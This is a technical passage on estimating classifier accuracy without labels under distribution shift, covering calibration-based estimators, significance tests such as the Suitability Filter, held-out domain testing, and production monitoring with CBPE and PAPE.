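- **From class proportions to calibration.** Group the inputs that have the same raw score. The share of positives in each group is the calibrated probability for that score.
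- **From accuracy to class proportions.** Measure accuracy separately among predicted positives and predicted negatives. The correct positives and the incorrect negatives together are all the true positives.

The two remaining reductions combine these. For the X-ray model after label shift, the patients correctly diagnosed with pneumonia and those incorrectly diagnosed as healthy make up 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.016 = 10% of all patients, which is the share who are sick.

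Garg and colleagues proved that no method can predict accuracy correctly under every shift without target labels. By the equivalence, no method can calibrate every classifier under every shift without them either, because one could use its output to predict accuracy. Recalibration therefore still requires an assumption about the shift, but the assumption is about the calibration map instead of the accuracy estimate.

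In the X-ray example, assuming covariate shift means weighting every cloudy image by 0.6 and every clear one by 1.6. The weights are equal within each group, so the calibration map doesn't change and AC stays at 83%, whereas correcting for label shift lowers it to 72%.

*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) first estimates target accuracy by modifying the source accuracy, then adjusts the confidences to match that estimate. The paper reports significantly better calibration than importance weighting on several standard datasets. But the adjusted confidences can't provide an independent accuracy estimate, since average confidence (AC) would mostly return the estimate they were adjusted to match.

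### Borrowing methods across the three problems

Moreo turned the proofs into working estimators by replacing the perfect solutions with real methods. The table gives their MAE in predicting accuracy, in points. For covariate shift, three language models classified reviews from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, with test sets of 250 reviews that mixed source and target in varying proportions. The label shift column is for logistic regression on the ten datasets mentioned above.

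| Estimator | Covariate shift, all pairs | Covariate shift, Yelp as source | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 5.0 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| AC | 4.2 | 3.8 | Not tested |
| DoC, regression | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| ATC | 3.8 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| LEAP | 4.9 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Recalibration with CPCS | 7.6 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Recalibration with TransCal | 10.2 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Recalibration with LaSCal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 |

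(The AC row is a method that Moreo borrowed from the estimation of class proportions. It averages the probabilities separately among predicted positives and predicted negatives, which with two classes gives the mean confidence.)

CPCS and TransCal were designed for covariate shift, but over all pairs they did worse than assuming that accuracy doesn't change. They did slightly better than that assumption when the source was Yelp, whose reviews of businesses differ most from the film reviews on the other two sites. AC without weighting did much better than both. The small test sets may be part of the reason. Splitting 250 reviews by predicted class left the discriminator with few target examples, so its weights were probably poor.

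TransCal had the lowest errors of all methods in estimating class proportions under covariate shift, and beat all four dedicated methods at once on 63% of the test sets. Moreo suggests that its probabilities are right on average over a dataset but not at a finer level. The low errors may also be due to the balanced data. All three collections are half positive and half negative, so always answering 50% would be off by only about 2.5 points on random samples of 250, and TransCal's errors were roughly 2 to 4 points. Moving every probability towards 50% would therefore give good estimates of class proportions here but bad estimates of accuracy.

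Calibration gained most from methods borrowed from other tasks. Under covariate shift, methods derived from DoC and from averaging probabilities beat ordinary recalibration on the source overall, while none of the dedicated calibration methods did. Under label shift, DMCal, a new method, came close to EM. It finds the mixture of the source's positive and negative score histograms that best matches the target's histogram, then calculates the share of positives in each bin. The best methods for estimating class proportions under one kind of shift tended to be among the worst under the other, so choosing a method requires knowing which shift has occurred.

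### What a lower ECE means for the accuracy estimate

Because AC's error can't exceed the ECE on the target, reducing that ECE from 20% to 5% guarantees that AC is within 5 points. A smaller reduction can make AC worse. Suppose we apply different temperatures to the X-ray model after label shift, when its accuracy is 72%:

| Temperature | Confidence, cloudy | Confidence, clear | ECE | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
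| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 23% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 25% | 83% |
| 1.7 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 29% | 72% |

A temperature of 0.6 nearly minimizes ECE but increases AC's error from 11 points to 21. A temperature of 1.7 raises ECE but makes AC almost exact, because overconfidence on cloudy images cancels underconfidence on clear ones.

Park and colleagues published enough detail to check this on real classifiers. They report the ECE and the part of it that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. AC's error is that part minus the rest of the ECE, which comes from underconfidence. The table shows this error in points, averaged over ten runs, with positive values where AC was too high.

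| Source → target | Temperature scaling | With weights | With weights and new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | +36.9 | +7.3 | +8.4 |
| MNIST → USPS | +11.6 | +15.8 | +9.8 |
| SVHN → MNIST | +28.6 | +26.1 | +16.2 |
| MNIST → SVHN | +10.0 | +25.4 | +6.6 |
| DSLR → Amazon | +66.2 | +65.9 | −13.1 |

Nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy on the digits were overconfidence, so AC improved or worsened almost as much as the ECE did. On the shift from DSLR to Amazon, where the classifier's true accuracy was 30%, CPCS with new features overcorrected, moving AC from 66 points too high to 13 points too low.

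ATC depends only on the order of the scores, so a calibration map that preserves this order leaves ATC's estimate unchanged, however much the map lowers the ECE.

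## Testing an estimator on known shifts

Checking whether an estimator's assumption holds on the target requires target labels. Without them, one can still test how well the estimator does on other shifts that have labels, such as images from hospitals that were not in the training data.

### Holding out whole domains

A domain is a group of data with a common origin, such as one hospital, one month or one camera. The check has four steps:

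1. Set aside several labelled domains. Don't use them to train the classifier, fit the temperature or set ATC's threshold.
2. Hide the labels of one domain and estimate accuracy on it as if it were a real target.
3. Reveal the labels and record the signed error, which is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy.
4. Repeat for the other domains. Report the largest overestimate as well as the MAE.

Splitting the pooled data at random would leave no shift to test, because every part would contain images from every hospital.

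The invented numbers below show why the MAE is not enough to judge an estimator. Suppose a hospital will use a classifier only if its estimated accuracy is at least 75%.

| Hospital | True accuracy | Estimator 1 | Error | Estimator 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 85% | +1 | 80% | −4 |
| B | 81% | 80% | −1 | 78% | −3 |
| C | 86% | 86% | 0 | 81% | −5 |
| D | 79% | 80% | +1 | 76% | −3 |
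| E | 83% | 82% | −1 | 79% | −4 |
| F | 64% | 80% | +16 | 69% | +5 |

Estimator 1 has the lower MAE, at 3.3 points compared with 4.0 for estimator 2. But using it would lead to approving the classifier at hospital F, where more than a third of the diagnoses are wrong. Estimator 2 leads to the right decision at all six hospitals. Estimator 1's mean signed error doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is only +2.7 points.

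Real estimators show a similar pattern. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) compared three earlier estimators across many benchmarks and training methods. Their estimates were good on average but usually too high, and the overestimate grew as true accuracy fell. Plotting the signed error against true accuracy is therefore useful, as is including some domains where the classifier does badly.

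Choosing only whole years or only whole regions as held-out domains can also hide a failure. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on satellite images from 2002 to 2012. Accuracy was 55.5% on all images from 2016 but 33.5% on African images from 2016 and 2017. From 2016 to 2017, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.6% in Europe and rose from 53.6% to 59.5% in Asia.

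A test on a handful of domains can easily miss rare failures. If an estimator is badly wrong on one domain in ten, six randomly chosen domains will include no failures 53% of the time. A test needs 29 domains to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Each domain also needs enough labels to measure accuracy precisely. With 400 labelled inputs and an accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an apparent estimator error of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

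If there are too few domains to set any aside permanently, one can leave out each in turn and retrain the classifier on the rest. But this tests the whole procedure rather than the particular classifier the hospital will use.

### Keeping tuning and testing apart

The held-out domains give a fair test only if they differ from the tuning domains as much as the real target will. If DoC's regression is fitted on images with Gaussian noise and tested on images with another kind of noise, a good result may show only that the two kinds of noise are similar. This is a form of leakage, because the estimator gets information about the test during tuning.

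Guillory and colleagues guarded against leakage by putting all shifts with known similarities in the same group. They fitted the regression on one group and tested it on the others. The next table gives the resulting MAE in points. The first group of corruptions contains noise, weather and digital distortion, and the second contains mostly blur.

| DoC fitted on | First corruption group | Second corruption group | Natural shifts |
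|---|---|---|---|
| First corruption group | | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Second corruption group | 3.2 | | 6.6 |
| Natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 | |
| Nothing (direct form) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

Fitting on either group of corruptions reduced the error on the other group and on natural shifts. Fitting on natural shifts made the estimates for corruptions worse than no fitting, and more than doubled the error on the second group. Confidence probably lags further behind accuracy on natural shifts, so the fitted line overcorrects on corruptions.

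A test on corruptions alone would have rated the Fréchet distance equal to DoC, although it did worse than AC on natural shifts.

Choosing an estimator or a score is also a form of tuning. If someone tries ten combinations on the held-out hospitals and keeps the best, its error on those hospitals will be misleadingly low. They need to measure its error on other hospitals that they didn't use to make the choice.

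### The BREEDS regression experiment

Garg and colleagues used BREEDS to test how well a correction fitted on familiar subpopulations works on unseen ones. They built 99 shifted versions of the familiar subpopulations, 95 of them with corruptions, and fitted a regression for DoC on these using a robust method, which limits the influence of unusual datasets. They then applied the fitted line to the unseen subpopulations.

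On Living-17, fitting reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points, while ATC, with confidence as its score, had an error of 10.22 points without fitting. The appendix gives results for all four datasets, with slightly different figures for Living-17.

| Dataset | ATC, not fitted | DoC, not fitted | DoC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 8.01 | 22.18 | 8.63 |
| Entity-30 | 10.21 | 24.71 | 12.28 |
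| Living-17 | 10.07 | 24.32 | 13.65 |
| Nonliving-26 | 19.37 | 29.91 | 18.13 |

The regression removed between 39% and 61% of DoC's error. The fitted estimates were still off by 9 to 18 points, even though the unseen subpopulations had the same corruptions as the familiar ones, which made the test easier in one respect.

In Garg and colleagues' plots for Living-17, the relation between DoC's estimate and true accuracy followed one line for familiar subpopulations and a clearly different one for unseen subpopulations. Suppose that, for corrupted pictures of familiar dog breeds, accuracy falls by 15 points whenever mean confidence falls by 10. If confidence also falls by 10 points for new breeds but accuracy falls by 25, the direct form of DoC predicts a 10-point fall and overestimates accuracy by 15 points. The form fitted to the familiar breeds predicts a 15-point fall and overestimates accuracy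 by 10 points.

A correction learned from synthetic shifts can therefore remove the part of the error that the real shift shares with them. Corrupting images shows how confidence responds to poor image quality, but not to a breed missing from the data. ATC has a lower error on three of the datasets, but an error of 8 to 19 points is still large, so this result doesn't show that ATC avoids the problem.

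*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that tests usually simulate either a change in the population or a fault in the data, although the two can occur together. An estimator that passes a test on older patients and another on blurred images may still fail on blurred images of older patients.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

AC, DoC and ATC are all computed from the same softmax outputs, so they can fail together when the model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. Agreement among them therefore doesn't guarantee that their estimates are accurate.

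Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy and 90% mean confidence on the source data. At a new hospital, it gives every image a confidence of 0.97 because of an unfamiliar scanner, but only 60% of its predictions are right. AC and DoC both estimate 97% accuracy, and ATC estimates 100% if its threshold is below 0.97. The three estimates are then within 3 points of each other, but all are at least 37 points too high. Similarly, AC and the direct form of DoC were both off by about 47 points on ImageNet-A.

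Agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimators made independent errors, but using a second network doesn't ensure this. Generalised disagreement equality (GDE) trains two networks on the same data with different randomness, and estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which their predictions differ. Because the networks share training data, they can make the same mistakes, which GDE doesn't count. In Garg and colleagues' tests with DenseNets, GDE's estimation error on the unseen BREEDS subpopulations was 21 to 30 points, only 0.3 to 3.1 points lower than AC's.

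*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* argues for an outside model for this reason. Its method, FRAP, combines the classifier's probabilities with those of a vision-language model, weighting each model by its confidence. It then scores each prediction by its agreement with the combined probabilities and sets a threshold on this score, much as ATC does.

The combination is only partly independent of the classifier. FRAP sets the outside model's temperature to make its outputs resemble the classifier's, and it gives a confident classifier a large weight even when the classifier is wrong. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.97 and the outside model gives the right class 0.60. The classifier's weight is 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.60) = 0.62, so the combination still gives the wrong class a probability of 0.75.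 FRAP's error also depends on the choice of outside model. It averaged 6.53 points with CLIP but 7.32 with SigLIP, a similar model. COTT, which uses no outside model, averaged 6.72.

#### Looking for the worst plausible labels

Rosenfeld and Garg take a more cautious approach and calculate an upper limit on the error. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The critic is a linear classifier that uses the original network's internal features or logits. If even this critic rarely disagrees with the original on target inputs, they consider a large error there unlikely.

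The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the share of target inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, minus the same share on the source. With n_P source inputs and n_Q target inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q))

For example, suppose an X-ray classifier has a 5% error rate on images from fixed machines, and a critic disagrees with it on 1% of those images and 36% of images from portable machines. Then Δ is 35 points. With 10,000 images from each source and a probability of 95%, the last term is 2.7 points. The error rate on images from portable machines is therefore at most 5 + 35 + 2.7 = 42.7%, so accuracy is at least 57.3%.

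The bound assumes that the critic's Δ is at least as large as the Δ the true labels would give. This held in nearly all of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, and the bound remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. The assumption can still fail. If the network's features had the same distribution for fixed and portable machines, no critic using those features could disagree more often on portable images, so Δ would be close to zero even if the classifier got many of them wrong.

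### The Suitability Filter

A hospital may need a decision more than an estimate: has accuracy fallen by more than it can accept? The Suitability Filter of Pouget and colleagues turns confidence signals into a statistical test of this question. It works as follows:

1. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable fall in accuracy.
2. Compute twelve signals for each input, including confidence, entropy, energy and the gap between the two largest logits.
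3. On one set of labelled source data, fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier is right.
4. Use it to estimate the probability of a correct prediction for each input in a second source set and in the target set.
5. Test whether the mean probability on the target, μ_Q, is more than m below the mean on the source, μ_P.

The two hypotheses are

H₀: μ_Q < μ_P − m

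H₁: μ_Q ≥ μ_P − m

This is a non-inferiority test, which is also used to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the classifier is unsuitable. If the test rejects H₀, the result is "suitable", and otherwise it is "inconclusive". A classifier therefore can't pass just because the sample is too small to show harm.

The filter uses Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. If s_P and s_Q are the standard deviations of the estimated probabilities, and μ̂ denotes a sample mean, then

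t = (μ̂_Q + m − μ̂_P) / √(s_P²/n_P + s_Q²/n_Q)

At the 5% significance level, t must exceed about 1.65 for large samples. Suppose the means are 0.80 on the source and 0.78 on the target, both standard deviations are 0.2, and the margin is 0.05. With 1,000 inputs in each set, t is 3.4 and the classifier passes. With 100 in each, t is 1.1 and the result is inconclusive.

#### What the error guarantee covers

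If the two samples are independent and their means are roughly normally distributed, the test wrongly rejects H₀ at most 5% of the time. But H₀ is about the estimated probabilities, and the hospital cares about accuracy. To connect the two, let g_P and g_Q be the gaps between mean estimated probability and accuracy on the source and target. Pouget and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to accuracy if one replaces the margin with

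m′ = m + g_P − g_Q

(Their definition of the gap has the opposite sign from the one in their proof. The formula here follows the proof.)

The correction g_Q − g_P is the error of DoC, computed with the estimated probabilities in place of confidence. Without the correction, the filter is in effect a significance test on DoC and relies on the gap being the same in source and target.

Suppose the estimates in the example are right on the source but 6 points too high on the target. True accuracy has then fallen from 80% to 72%, which is more than the margin allows. With 1,000 inputs in each set, the uncorrected filter would still approve the classifier about 96% of the time instead of 5%. More unlabelled data would bring the approval rate closer to 100%. The corrected margin is −1 point, so the classifier would pass only if its estimated accuracy were at least a point higher on the target than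 on the source.

Computing the correction requires g_Q, and Pouget and colleagues state that there is no guarantee without it. They suggest occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from the user. But with 100 labels, the measured gap in this example would have a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points, nearly as large as the margin.

#### Results on satellite images, cells and comments

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero and no correction. The table gives the share of the filter's decisions that were correct and the share of unsuitable target sets it approved.

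| Target sets | Correct decisions | Unsuitable sets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, familiar years | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Microscope images, familiar experiments | 100% | 0% |
| Microscope images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 93.3% | 0.2% |

In nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. The tests involve only three trained networks and 46 target sets, many of which share images, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

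The low rates of wrong approval are surprising, because the filter often overestimated accuracy on the satellite images. Pouget and colleagues found that the overestimates grew more slowly than accuracy fell. The estimates then still fall when accuracy falls, which is enough for a correct decision with a margin of zero but may not be with a larger one. If accuracy falls by 8 points and the estimate by 4, the filter correctly withholds approval with a margin of zero but wrongly approves with a margin of 5 points. In an illustration with a 5-point margin, Pouget and colleagues found that miscalibration raised the rate of wrong approvals.

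The filter's accuracy also depends on which signals it uses. On the later satellite images, it did as well with energy alone as with all twelve signals, making 91.9% of its decisions correctly. With only the standard deviation of the logits, it approved 81% of unsuitable sets from those images, compared with 17% from the familiar years, so a test on familiar data would have greatly understated how often it approves unsuitable sets.

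The filter is designed for covariate shift and doesn't cover label shift. In the earlier example where pneumonia becomes rarer, mean confidence rises from 80% to 83% while accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. Given enough images, the model would pass the filter even if the margin were zero.

Other tests start from the null hypothesis that nothing is wrong and raise an alarm when there is evidence of harm. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is fine. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its test has little power against some shifts that make the model worse. Repeating either kind of test raises the chance of at least one error. A classifier just beyond the margin has a 5% chance of passing each Suitability Filter test, and so a 93% chance of passing at least one of 52 independent weekly tests. Sequential alarms, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered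 Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), instead limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole series.

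## Monitoring a model in production

A bank that uses a classifier to predict loan defaults gets new predictions every day but waits months or years to learn which were right. For card fraud, the wait is usually days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period.

Many firms watch the inputs or the model's scores in the meantime. A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which is the sum of (q − p) · ln(q / p) over bands of the data, where p and q are a band's old and new shares. Firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift.

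PSI doesn't show whether a shift is harmful. Suppose half of all applicants fall in a low-risk band, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half in a high-risk band, where it is right 70% of the time. If the low-risk band grows to 72% of applicants, PSI is 0.21 and accuracy rises from 82.5% to 88%. If the high-risk band grows to 72%, PSI is again 0.21, but accuracy falls to 77%.

A confidence-based monitor estimates the metric itself:

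1. Choose a reference period whose labels have arrived and whose data the model did not see in training. Fit a calibration map on it. These data are the source.
2. Split later predictions into windows, such as 500 consecutive predictions or one month's predictions. Each window is a sample from a target that may have shifted.
3. Estimate the metric for each window from the calibrated probabilities.
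4. Raise an alarm if the estimate crosses a limit.
5. When a window's labels arrive, measure the metric and compare it with the estimate.

If a loan's outcome takes a year to become known, even the newest reference data are a year old.

### Estimating a whole confusion matrix

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events. If 3% of borrowers default, a model that never predicts default is 97% accurate. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) to estimate the whole confusion matrix for two-class problems.

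CBPE starts from the calibrated probability s that a borrower will default. If the model predicts default, the prediction adds s to the expected number of true positives and 1 − s to the expected number of false positives. If the model predicts repayment, it adds s to the false negatives and 1 − s to the true negatives. Here are five predictions:

| Probability of default | Prediction | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
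|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Default | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 0.7 | Default | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| 0.6 | Default | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| 0.3 | Repayment | | | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | Repayment | | | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The estimates follow from the totals:

- Accuracy is (2.2 + 1.6) / 5 = 76%, which is also the AC estimate.
- Precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real, is 2.2 / 3 = 73%.
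- Recall, the share of real defaults that the model predicts, is about 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.4) = 85%.

CBPE can also give a probability for every possible value of a metric. The number of true positives among the three predicted defaults follows a Poisson binomial distribution, described earlier for AC. It is 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378, 2 with probability 0.456, 1 with probability 0.154 and 0 with probability 0.012. Precision is this number divided by 3, so it is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 with the same probabilities.

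Recall is harder to compute because the number of real defaults is also uncertain. CBPE computes the recall for every possible pair of true-positive and false-negative counts and weights it by the pair's probability. For the five predictions, the mean of this distribution is 86.4%, slightly above the 84.6% from dividing the totals. The difference shrinks quickly with more predictions, averaging less than 0.1 percentage points at 100 predictions in simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues. They recommend the full distribution for small windows and the totals for windows of about 500 predictions or more, unless the user also wants an interval. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) proves that the distributions of several such metrics are approximately normal, which offers another shortcut.

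Like AC, CBPE is unbiased for accuracy and precision if the model is calibrated on the target. But the precision estimate depends only on calibration among the predicted defaults, so calibration errors that cancel out in the accuracy estimate can still distort the precision estimate.

### Tests on tables and on the sky

Kivimäki and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier on each of eight datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular data with real shifts. They drew 1,000 windows of 500 predictions from ordinary test data and from shifted data. The table gives the error of CBPE's estimates on five of the shifted sets, in percentage points.

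| Dataset | Calibration error | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| College Scorecard | 3.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Income | 5.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Hypertension | 14.8 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| ASSISTments | 31.9 | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 26.2 |

(The paper calls these figures mean absolute errors, but some are too small for that. On unshifted hospital data, for example, the model's accuracy was 66.6%. Chance alone gives accuracy in a window of 500 a standard deviation of 2.1 points, yet the reported error is 0.4. The figures are probably the gap between the average estimate and the true value, which leaves out most of the chance variation.)

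On unshifted data, accuracy estimates were off by at most 0.4 points and F1 estimates by at most 2. The worst failure was on ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly and the shifted data come from other schools. True accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, but the estimate was still about 90%.

The F1 error on the hypertension data is small only by luck. The errors are consistent with a precision estimate that was 11 points too low and a recall estimate that was 6 points too high, which nearly cancel in F1. A monitor that tracked only F1 would have seemed very accurate on this data.

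Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources*, had already tested CBPE in astronomy, with position in the sky replacing time. They trained three models on data from one band of the sky to distinguish quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, from stars and ordinary galaxies. They then tested the models on about 350,000 objects from a much wider area.

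F1 was about 0.8 over most of the sky but dropped to about 0.2 in two regions where the Milky Way makes stars far more common. CBPE predicted both drops and many of the smaller fluctuations. Its estimates explained 74% to 92% of the variation in F1 and were off by an average of 11% to 12% of the true value, or nearly 0.1 where F1 was 0.8. The estimates are accurate enough to find the regions where a model fails but not to detect a small decline.

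### Window size, sampling error and bias

Larger windows reduce sampling error, but some metrics need larger windows than others. If a model predicts default for 5% of borrowers, a window of 500 borrowers contains about 25 predicted defaults. If each prediction has a 70% chance of being right, precision has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. A window of 5,000 reduces this to 3 points. In the TableShift tests, 3% of people in the ordinary unemployment data were unemployed, and the reported spread (two standard deviations) was 0.7 points for accuracy but 17 points for precision.

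However, large windows are slow to show changes in accuracy. A bank with 100 new loans a day needs 50 days to fill a window of 5,000. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% halfway through, the average accuracy over the window is 85%, so the fall looks half as large as it is.

A larger window does not reduce bias from poor calibration. Suppose every prediction has a confidence of 0.90, but only 87% are right. The table shows how often a 95% interval around the estimate would contain the window's true accuracy, using a normal approximation.

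| Predictions in window | Estimate and 95% interval | Share of intervals containing the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% ± 5.9 | 80% |
| 500 | 90% ± 2.6 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 90% ± 1.3 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 90% ± 0.6 | 0% |

If miscalibration biases the accuracy estimate, the interval narrows around the wrong value as the window grows. The CBPE paper reports roughly correct coverage for its intervals with windows of 100 to 1,000 predictions, but its simulation drew the labels from the model's own probabilities, so there was no calibration bias.

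### Alarm limits

Control charts, which Walter Shewhart pioneered at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor factory production, are a standard way to set alarm limits. The mean and standard deviation come from a period when the process was working normally, and a new value more than three standard deviations from the mean raises an alarm. For a model with 90% accuracy and windows of 500 predictions, the limits are 86% and 94%. If nothing changes, about 99.7% of windows stay within them.

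Those limits are right for measured accuracy but too wide for estimated accuracy, which doesn't depend on which predictions happen to be correct. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean confidence of 500 predictions has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. An estimate of 87% would then be more than four standard deviations below normal but still above the 86% limit. Estimates for windows in the reference period give better limits. A bank may also want a second limit at the lowest accuracy it can accept, because a statistically clear fall of 2 points may not matter.

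NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, implements confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) and lets users set alarm thresholds for each metric. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* lists two conditions for accurate estimates: a large enough set of observations, and probabilities that are well calibrated or can be calibrated.

In their earlier study of AC, Kivimäki and colleagues found NannyML's confidence bands far too wide. The library calculated one fixed width from the variation of the labels in the reference period. That variation includes differences in confidence between predictions, which are already known in each window. For the unshifted data in their simulation, a fixed 95% band for 500 predictions would extend about 2.7 points either side of the estimate, compared with about 2.1 points for the Poisson binomial interval, which adapts to the confidences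 in each window. Kivimäki and colleagues, two of whom worked at NannyML, wrote that they were adding the Poisson binomial method to the library.

Checking many windows also produces false alarms. With one window a day and limits at three standard deviations, a model that hasn't changed has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year. Monitoring several metrics makes this more likely.

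### PAPE: recalibrating for each window

CBPE fits its calibration map once, on the reference period. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) introduced probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which fits a new map for each window. PAPE uses the discriminator and importance weights described earlier, with the reference data as the source and the window as the target. CBPE then estimates the metrics from the recalibrated probabilities. In the earlier X-ray example, PAPE would lower a confidence of 0.8 to 0.65 for a window of portable images and raise it to 0.95 for a window of fixed-machine images.

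PAPE uses the new probabilities only for estimation, so the model's predictions stay the same and the calibration map doesn't have to preserve the order of the scores. Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy or precision can't exceed the calibration error that remains on the window's distribution, but this guarantee doesn't extend to F1.

They tested PAPE on American census data, using five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained five types of classifier on data from 2015, used 2016 as the reference period, and split 2017 and 2018 into windows of 2,000 people. After excluding small datasets and models that did worse than guessing, they had 959 combinations of model and dataset and 36,557 windows.

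The next table gives each estimator's error in units of the metric's standard error. The standard error measures how much the metric varies by chance between windows of 2,000 predictions. For a model with 80% accuracy, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points. The root mean square (RMS) error gives large mistakes more weight.

| Estimator | Accuracy, mean error | Accuracy, RMS error | F1, mean error | F1, RMS error |
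|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change from reference period | 1.62 | 2.88 | 2.53 | 8.23 |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 | 5.41 | 2.06 | 4.74 |
| COT | 2.10 | 4.31 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.79 | 2.97 | 9.06 |
| DoC, regression | 1.13 | 1.80 | 2.56 | 8.52 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.03 | 2.12 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.74 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 1.34 |

Reverse testing trains a second model to reproduce the first model's predictions on the window, then measures the second model's performance on the labelled reference data. Importance weighting computes the metric directly from the weighted reference labels.

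PAPE did best on every measure. Its average advantage over CBPE was small because both were close to the lowest error that chance allows. Even if performance had been stable, assuming no change would have given a mean error of about 0.8. PAPE's lower RMS errors show that its advantage came mainly from avoiding large errors, and this advantage was greatest when performance changed a lot. When performance changed by less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

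ATC and DoC estimated F1 poorly, but they were designed to estimate accuracy, and Białek and colleagues had to adapt them to F1. They report that PAPE's lead was statistically significant, but the windows are not independent because up to five classifiers share each dataset.

PAPE also has the usual limits of importance weighting. NannyML's *Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE)* warns that the method will probably fail if the inputs move into regions that the reference data don't cover. The method needs enough data to train the discriminator, and Białek and colleagues expect it to work best with few features, which makes it much better suited to census records than to X-rays.

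Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the software. Three of the PAPE paper's four authors work at NannyML, as do two of the CBPE paper's four authors and most of the astronomy study's. The label-shift comparison by Volpi and colleagues is an exception, but it used an adapted version of CBPE.

### When the estimate stays flat

Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 borrowers a month. It gives 800 of them a 5% probability of default and predicts that they will repay. It gives the other 200 a 60% probability and predicts that they will default. These probabilities are correct at first. Then interest rates rise, and the default rates become 15% and 70%, even though the new borrowers' applications look just like the old ones.

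| | CBPE estimate, before and after | True value before | True value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% | 54% |

This is concept shift. The model's outputs haven't changed, so CBPE's estimates haven't either. PAPE doesn't correct them, because the discriminator finds no difference between the old and new inputs and every weight is 1. The model now misses nearly half of all defaults, but the monitor shows no change. Solozobov argues that CBPE typically overestimates performance when the concept changes. Here it overestimates accuracy and recall but underestimates precision.

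Fraud makes the problem worse because criminals can make their transactions look legitimate. Solozobov added artificial shifts to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected every shift that changed the inputs but never detected concept shift that left them unchanged.

A fault in the data can have the same effect as concept shift. If a new application form asks for monthly instead of yearly income, the same number in the income field describes a different kind of borrower. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* criticises most performance estimators for relying on strong assumptions about where a change comes from.

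### Sequential alarms and labels carried forward

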